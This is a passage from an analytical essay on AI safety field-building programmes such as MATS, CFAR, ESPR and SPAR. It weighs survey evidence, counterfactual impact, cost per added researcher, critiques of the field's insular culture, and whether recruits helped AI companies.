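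A committee protects fellows from one person's odd tastes, but if most experts are wrong about which problems matter, a committee of experts will be wrong too. Complete freedom also has drawbacks, as Kaj Sotala found when he was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute. A beginner who adopts a mentor's agenda can at least learn how to finish a project. Some fellows then move on, and about 10 per cent of former MATS fellows have helped to found AI safety organisations or research teams. In autumn 2026 MATS added a separate track for people who want to start new projects, although the organisations they found may still pursue existing agendas.

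A twelve-week project is long enough to test a method on a few models, but seldom long enough to work out a new theory. One mentor at a MATS poster session thought a large majority of the projects were rather shallow. He had spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced little beyond some blog posts, but he believed it had helped him think more deeply afterwards. Even when mentors want fellows to do this kind of thinking, he pointed out, fellows' careers benefit most from results that others can easily recognise.

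The extension gives fellows more time, and this mentor had begun to choose people who would be happy to think for the whole period without producing much. But reviewers decide who gets an extension based partly on the plan and poster from the first twelve weeks, so a fellow with a slow, difficult idea has to show progress before she gets the time she needs.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has worked with about 60 fellows, asks applicants to spend around 12 hours on a research problem and send him the results. He says in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that his typical fellow becomes joint first author of at least one paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Publication also puts their work before reviewers who may not share his concerns about AI. Holden Karnofsky had asked the Singularity Institute in 2011 for this sort of achievement, one that outsiders could recognise.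 By autumn 2026 MATS counted more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. These show that other researchers find the work useful, which the Singularity Institute could not show Karnofsky, but not that the work makes a catastrophe less likely.

Some people who could do the research can't move to Berkeley for three months. Parents, carers and people with steady jobs may be unable to leave home, even with free housing and a stipend. MATS has reduced some of the barriers. It arranges J-1 visas for the United States, and about half of its fellows come from other countries. People who can't get an American visa can usually work in London, although MATS doesn't provide visa support there. Whether fellows can work remotely depends mainly on their mentor. Exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities can sometimes work twenty hours a week, but not if they are in the United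 States on a J-1 visa.

SPAR, a part-time remote programme without stipends, accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants have a significantly lower average effect on research. He grants that the comparison has many complications, since SPAR's participants have less time and MATS selects more strictly. The comparison therefore can't show how much living in Berkeley adds.

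A concentrated community can also put off people who live nearby. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says academics used to be suspicious of the field, as one would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She adds that AI safety has since become very popular in computer science departments, which have plenty of students. A student who wants to work on it can now join a university laboratory and keep their home life separate from the work.

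## How many researchers the programmes produced, and to what effect

Each programme reports on its own alumni and defines success differently, so readers cannot simply compare or add up their figures. Open Philanthropy ran two surveys that allow a rough comparison. It put the same questions to people from many backgrounds who were working on existential risk, or seemed likely to, and asked what had led them there. It had funded CFAR, MIRI, SPARC and the Future of Humanity Institute, among others, and wanted to know whether such grants worked.

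### The 2020 survey

The first survey ran from September to November 2020. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* says that invitations went mostly to people whose careers Open Philanthropy or its advisers expected to do a great deal of good, with a preference for people who had come to their notice since mid-2017. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Of the 242 people invited, 217 filled in the questionnaire, which probably took about three hours, and received $200 each.

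Respondents first listed anything that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar background and ability, and then picked the four most important. Later they rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places. A rating of "slightly helped" earned one point, "helped" earned three and "helped a lot" earned ten, with the same numbers subtracted for hindrance. In some versions of the results, Open Philanthropy also gave more weight to respondents whose careers it thought especially valuable. Credit for AIRCS or the MIRI summer programme went half to MIRI and half to CFAR, as Anna Salamon had recommended.

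80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the Future of Humanity Institute did well on several measures, as did the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI did about as well on some measures but worse on others. CFAR had the fourth-highest number of top-four listings, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed it. Much of OpenAI's score came from its own employees.

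The answers depended on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from its list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they named influences themselves. Some respondents may have been crediting it for the programmes it funded, and others may have been polite to a funder that could see who had written each answer.

Rose also warns that the survey mostly covers success stories. Someone who disliked a CFAR workshop and went into banking had almost no chance of being invited to take it. Even among these respondents, LessWrong, CFAR and other things associated with rationalists tended to draw negative reactions more often than the rest, though some of them still had a large positive effect overall. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to the whole effective altruism movement and had about ten times as many respondents, asked what had helped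 people's ability to do good and, separately, what had put them off being involved in the movement. Because the two questions measure different things, subtracting one set of answers from the other would not give a net effect.

One of Open Philanthropy's results was encouraging for the teenage camps. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, on average, but thought 16 would have been the best age. Many wished they had known about them before choosing what to study. The respondents were again people who had stayed, so the sample would not have included someone who adopted the ideas at 16 and regretted it at 22.

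### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey of 329 people in 2023. Asya Bergal, who works on its grants for recruiting and training, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) how many respondents named each influence, unprompted, among their top four. The table shows some of the most common influences and those closest to the programmes described here.

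| Influence | Respondents who listed it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| Redwood Research's machine-learning boot camps | 7 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

CFAR and SPARC are missing from Bergal's list, which includes influences that only five people named. The survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when CFAR's regular workshops had stopped, whereas most effects in the earlier survey dated from 2015 to 2018. CFAR's absence from the later list therefore doesn't show that its workshops could no longer change careers. MATS had barely started, so its six mentions are little evidence of its later effect.

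Yudkowsky's writing received 37 mentions, nearly twice as many as ESPR, Atlas and MATS together. A ranking by total mentions favours whatever reaches the most people, and essays and a free novel can reach far more people than a camp for 30 students, at almost no cost per reader. ESPR had taught a few hundred teenagers at most, so its seven mentions probably mean it had a larger effect per person than any website has on its average reader.

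Sixty per cent of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. She cautions that the sample was ad hoc, that some respondents came through recruiting organisations, and that respondents knew who was asking. A funder that pays for many of the routes into a field will find its grantees on many people's lists, whether or not those people needed them to enter it.

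### What would have happened anyway

Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor, who works at Google DeepMind, told Bergal how he had entered the field. He read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14, went to ESPR at 17 or 18, joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours. He had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead. Each of these influences may have been necessary, but if ESPR, the Cambridge group and 80,000 Hours each counted him as a success, adding up their totals would count him three times.

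Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told her that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He developed Apollo's research agenda at MATS and met some of its first staff there. But he had been preparing for a career in AI safety for years, and had a grant for research in the field before he became a fellow. By his account, MATS made a new organisation possible, but he would appear in the programme's graduate statistics only as one person in a job he already wanted.

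A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) tried to estimate this for local groups it had funded. It surveyed 145 members and judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of the movement's ideas. It then graded how much the group had probably contributed to each case, rating 64 contributions as weak, 19 as moderate and three as strong. The graders were assessing their own grants, so they had no obvious reason to understate the groups' effect. A count of active members would have included all 86, although the groups had clearly changed only three of them.

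A programme's cost per researcher is higher when we count only the people who would not have entered the field without it. Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people at $50,000 each, or $5 million in all, and 80 of them later work in AI safety. The cost is $62,500 per researcher. But if 60 of the 80 would have entered the field anyway, perhaps through a doctorate or another fellowship, the programme added only 20 researchers, at $250,000 each. The next table changes the number who would have entered anyway and keeps everything else the same.

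| Would have entered anyway | Researchers added | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | $125,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $250,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $500,000 |
| 78 | 2 | $2.5 million |

The placement rate is 80 per cent in every row. A fellowship can raise that rate by admitting people who are already committed to the field, but they are also the most likely to enter it without help. The placement rates MATS and Anthropic report could therefore fit any row of such a table.

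Counting only added researchers can also undervalue a programme. If the 20 added researchers each stayed for five years, they would provide 100 years of work. If the programme also led the 60 who would have entered anyway to start a year earlier, the field would gain another 60 years. CFAR's case studies of the MIRI summer fellows suggested a speed-up of this kind.

The budget leaves out other losses. If safety organisations have a fixed number of vacancies, an added researcher may take a job that someone else would have filled. Mentors give up time for their own research, and recruits give up other work. One reader of Bergal's post had met dozens of people with experience in areas such as public health who seemed pressured to move into AI whatever their skills or interests. Another reader answered that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI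 risk. If so, the net benefit still depends on what those doctors would have done for their patients or in public health.

The most practical way to check a programme's effect would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. People just above and just below a cut-off should be much alike, so if 80 per cent of those admitted and 60 per cent of those rejected were in the field two years later, the programme could reasonably take credit for the 20-point difference. MATS turns away plenty of applicants it could follow, but the placement figures from MATS and Anthropic include no such group.

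Even a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants would need careful interpretation. Ryan Kidd applied unsuccessfully to the Future of Humanity Institute before he joined the MATS pilot. In a study of the institute's applicants, he would count as someone who succeeded without it. If most rejected applicants find a place at a rival fellowship, each programme could look unnecessary even though the field would be much smaller if none of them existed. A rejection might also discourage someone who would have entered the field if she had never applied, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. Kairos, which runs the remote programme SPAR, has tried to word its decision emails so that promising people don't read too much into a rejection.

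### How the field passes on its assumptions

Head counts also treat recruits as if each had reached the same conclusion separately. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study the culture that recruits enter in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). "Epistemic culture" is a term from the sociology of science for the habits and institutions through which a group of experts produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The paper describes one such group but does not measure how many people it recruited.

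Ahmed and colleagues first trace how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. They then examine four ways in which the field develops and spreads these ideas: online community-building through careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's surveys gave a lot of credit to 80,000 Hours and to Yudkowsky's writing, which supports the importance of the online route. Residential programmes are not among the four, though a fellow in Berkeley is likely to encounter all four within weeks.

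These activities can reinforce one another. A student is persuaded to change careers by a forecast that dangerous AI is close, and finds a fellowship through a careers adviser or a forum. She then writes a paper that takes the forecast as its starting point, and the next student reads both. In the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the presenters summarise Ahmed's view more bluntly, describing a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". They also trace much of the field's outlook to American fear that China will build artificial general intelligence first. That fear might explain some people's interest in AI policy, but it doesn't fit the field's origins well, because Yudkowsky feared that a machine would escape everyone's control, whichever country built it.

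Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed and colleagues' paper as a description of a culture behind much current research and policymaking. If the culture has that much influence, it matters whether outsiders can correct its mistakes. But other sciences also have journals, prizes, forecasts and careers advisers. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities in depth, including people who work on the present-day harms of AI, so their paper can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. A good test would be how often the field drops a belief after criticism from people it did not train or fund.

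There is some reason to worry about the answer, because few people in the small circle of funders and grantees would gain by concluding that the recruiting had failed. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Two of the nine people whose stories she prints now work for Coefficient Giving, and Kidd runs MATS, one of its largest grantees. Bergal chose the nine partly as illustrations, and such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. Transformer also argues that researchers who fear existential risk escaped some of academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

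### Whether the recruits helped AI companies

A different complaint, from people who accept that AI could end humanity, is that these programmes helped the companies building it. The post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at those companies. It argues that the job board failed to warn applicants about risky past behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its descriptions made the companies look more careful than they had been. It guesses that half or more of the applicants might know little of this history. If so, the companies gained skilled staff and also benefited from the good reputation of the people who had recommended them.

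80,000 Hours replied that working at such a company could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a job outside safety. It pointed to its articles setting out the arguments on both sides, and said it listed only roles that fitted its published reasoning. This answers the charge that it hid the debate from people who read the articles, but not from applicants who see only the job board.

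There is little data on where people go after the programmes. MATS's career data show about eight former fellows in safety jobs for every one working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. The two groups' effects would cancel out if one capabilities researcher did as much harm as eight safety researchers did good, but nobody knows how the harm and good actually compare. Job titles are also an imperfect guide, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

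80,000 Hours reaches far more people than MATS. A commenter on *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* thought 80,000 Hours was probably more responsible than any other organisation for effective altruists working on AI capabilities. The commenter gave no count, and 80,000 Hours has so many readers that this would be likely even if only a small fraction of them took such jobs.

Some critics go further and argue that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people interested in existential risk. On that view, recruiting has probably done far more harm than good, whatever the average fellow went on to do. Defenders answer that anyone who blames the movement for speeding up these companies must also credit it with the wider effort to prevent a catastrophe. They doubt that the companies would have arrived much later without it, and think the world would have been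 less prepared for them. Both sides are guessing at what would have happened without the movement, and the effect of founding one large AI company could easily outweigh that of all the fellowships described here.

The case for placing safety researchers in the companies is more practical. They can study the newest models before release, teach the organisation how to run safety work, and influence colleagues who would never read LessWrong. Anyone who thinks their work does more harm than good also has to consider whether the companies should spend less on safety, which few people would welcome. The critics could reply that they object to the movement giving the companies its endorsement and extra talent, and would be happy for the companies to spend more on safety without its help.

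Scott Alexander described an older reason for staying on good terms with the companies in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines safety advocates shaming AI developers as climate campaigners shame oil companies. The campaign would do most damage to companies that respond to shaming, which he then took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and could let less careful rivals take the lead. The argument depends on the leading companies staying more careful than the rest, and friends and former housemates of their employees are badly placed to notice if that stops being true.

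Bergal accepts that recruiting can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas, putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make things worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an example of the harm. Her best guess, which she doesn't argue for in detail, is that the good has substantially outweighed the harm. The surveys can't settle the matter, because they measure what moved people into the field, not whether the field has made a catastrophe less likely.

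### Whether the field still needs more people

Bergal wants more of the field's talent to go into recruiting. A person who spends a short time persuading an equally able friend to devote a career to AI safety almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal calls this the multiplier effect. She thinks many of the people whom Apollo, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring could start or help lead recruiting organisations, and would achieve more that way.

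*Now What?*, an essay for people who want to build up the field, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everybody followed it, nobody would do the research. Bergal's claim is only about the next few hires, so a limited shift would not have that result. But she has no rigorous way to compare a new recruiter with a new researcher. Buck Shlegeris, who once interviewed candidates for MIRI and now heads Redwood, told her he didn't know how many such hires could found an organisation. He thought MATS had disproved any rule of thumb that would have advised against working on it early on.

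Progress in AI may weaken the case for recruiting researchers. One reader of the post expected AI to surpass top experts by 2028. He guessed that half the people who began serious work on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with the best AI systems at AI research. A newcomer who spent two years learning to run experiments might finish just as AI became better at running them. He thought that even someone managing a group of AI agents might soon be replaced by another agent if they knew too little about the subject.

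Another reader replied that most current alignment work is useless and that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research. This reader thought people in the field do more good by helping others understand the danger and by building tools that might let companies or governments coordinate. The first reader agreed that his argument applied much less to policy and communications, but added that people who can't contribute to research find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators, so they have fewer chances to do anything else.

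A third reader, however, expected much larger donations soon from people who had made money at Anthropic, along with wider public concern about AI. If that happens, the field will be short of people and projects worth funding, and programmes to produce them take time to set up.

Bergal thinks short timelines are mainly an argument against work with high-school students. She says some university students have gone from first involvement to useful work in less than a year. Atlas's staff gave a similar reason for closing their programme. Short timelines also weaken the case for long research apprenticeships, since a fellow who takes the MATS extension may spend well over a year in training.

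If AI systems take over most of the experiments, people will still have to choose the questions and decide whether to trust the answers, so the field may then need strategic judgement more than skill at running experiments.
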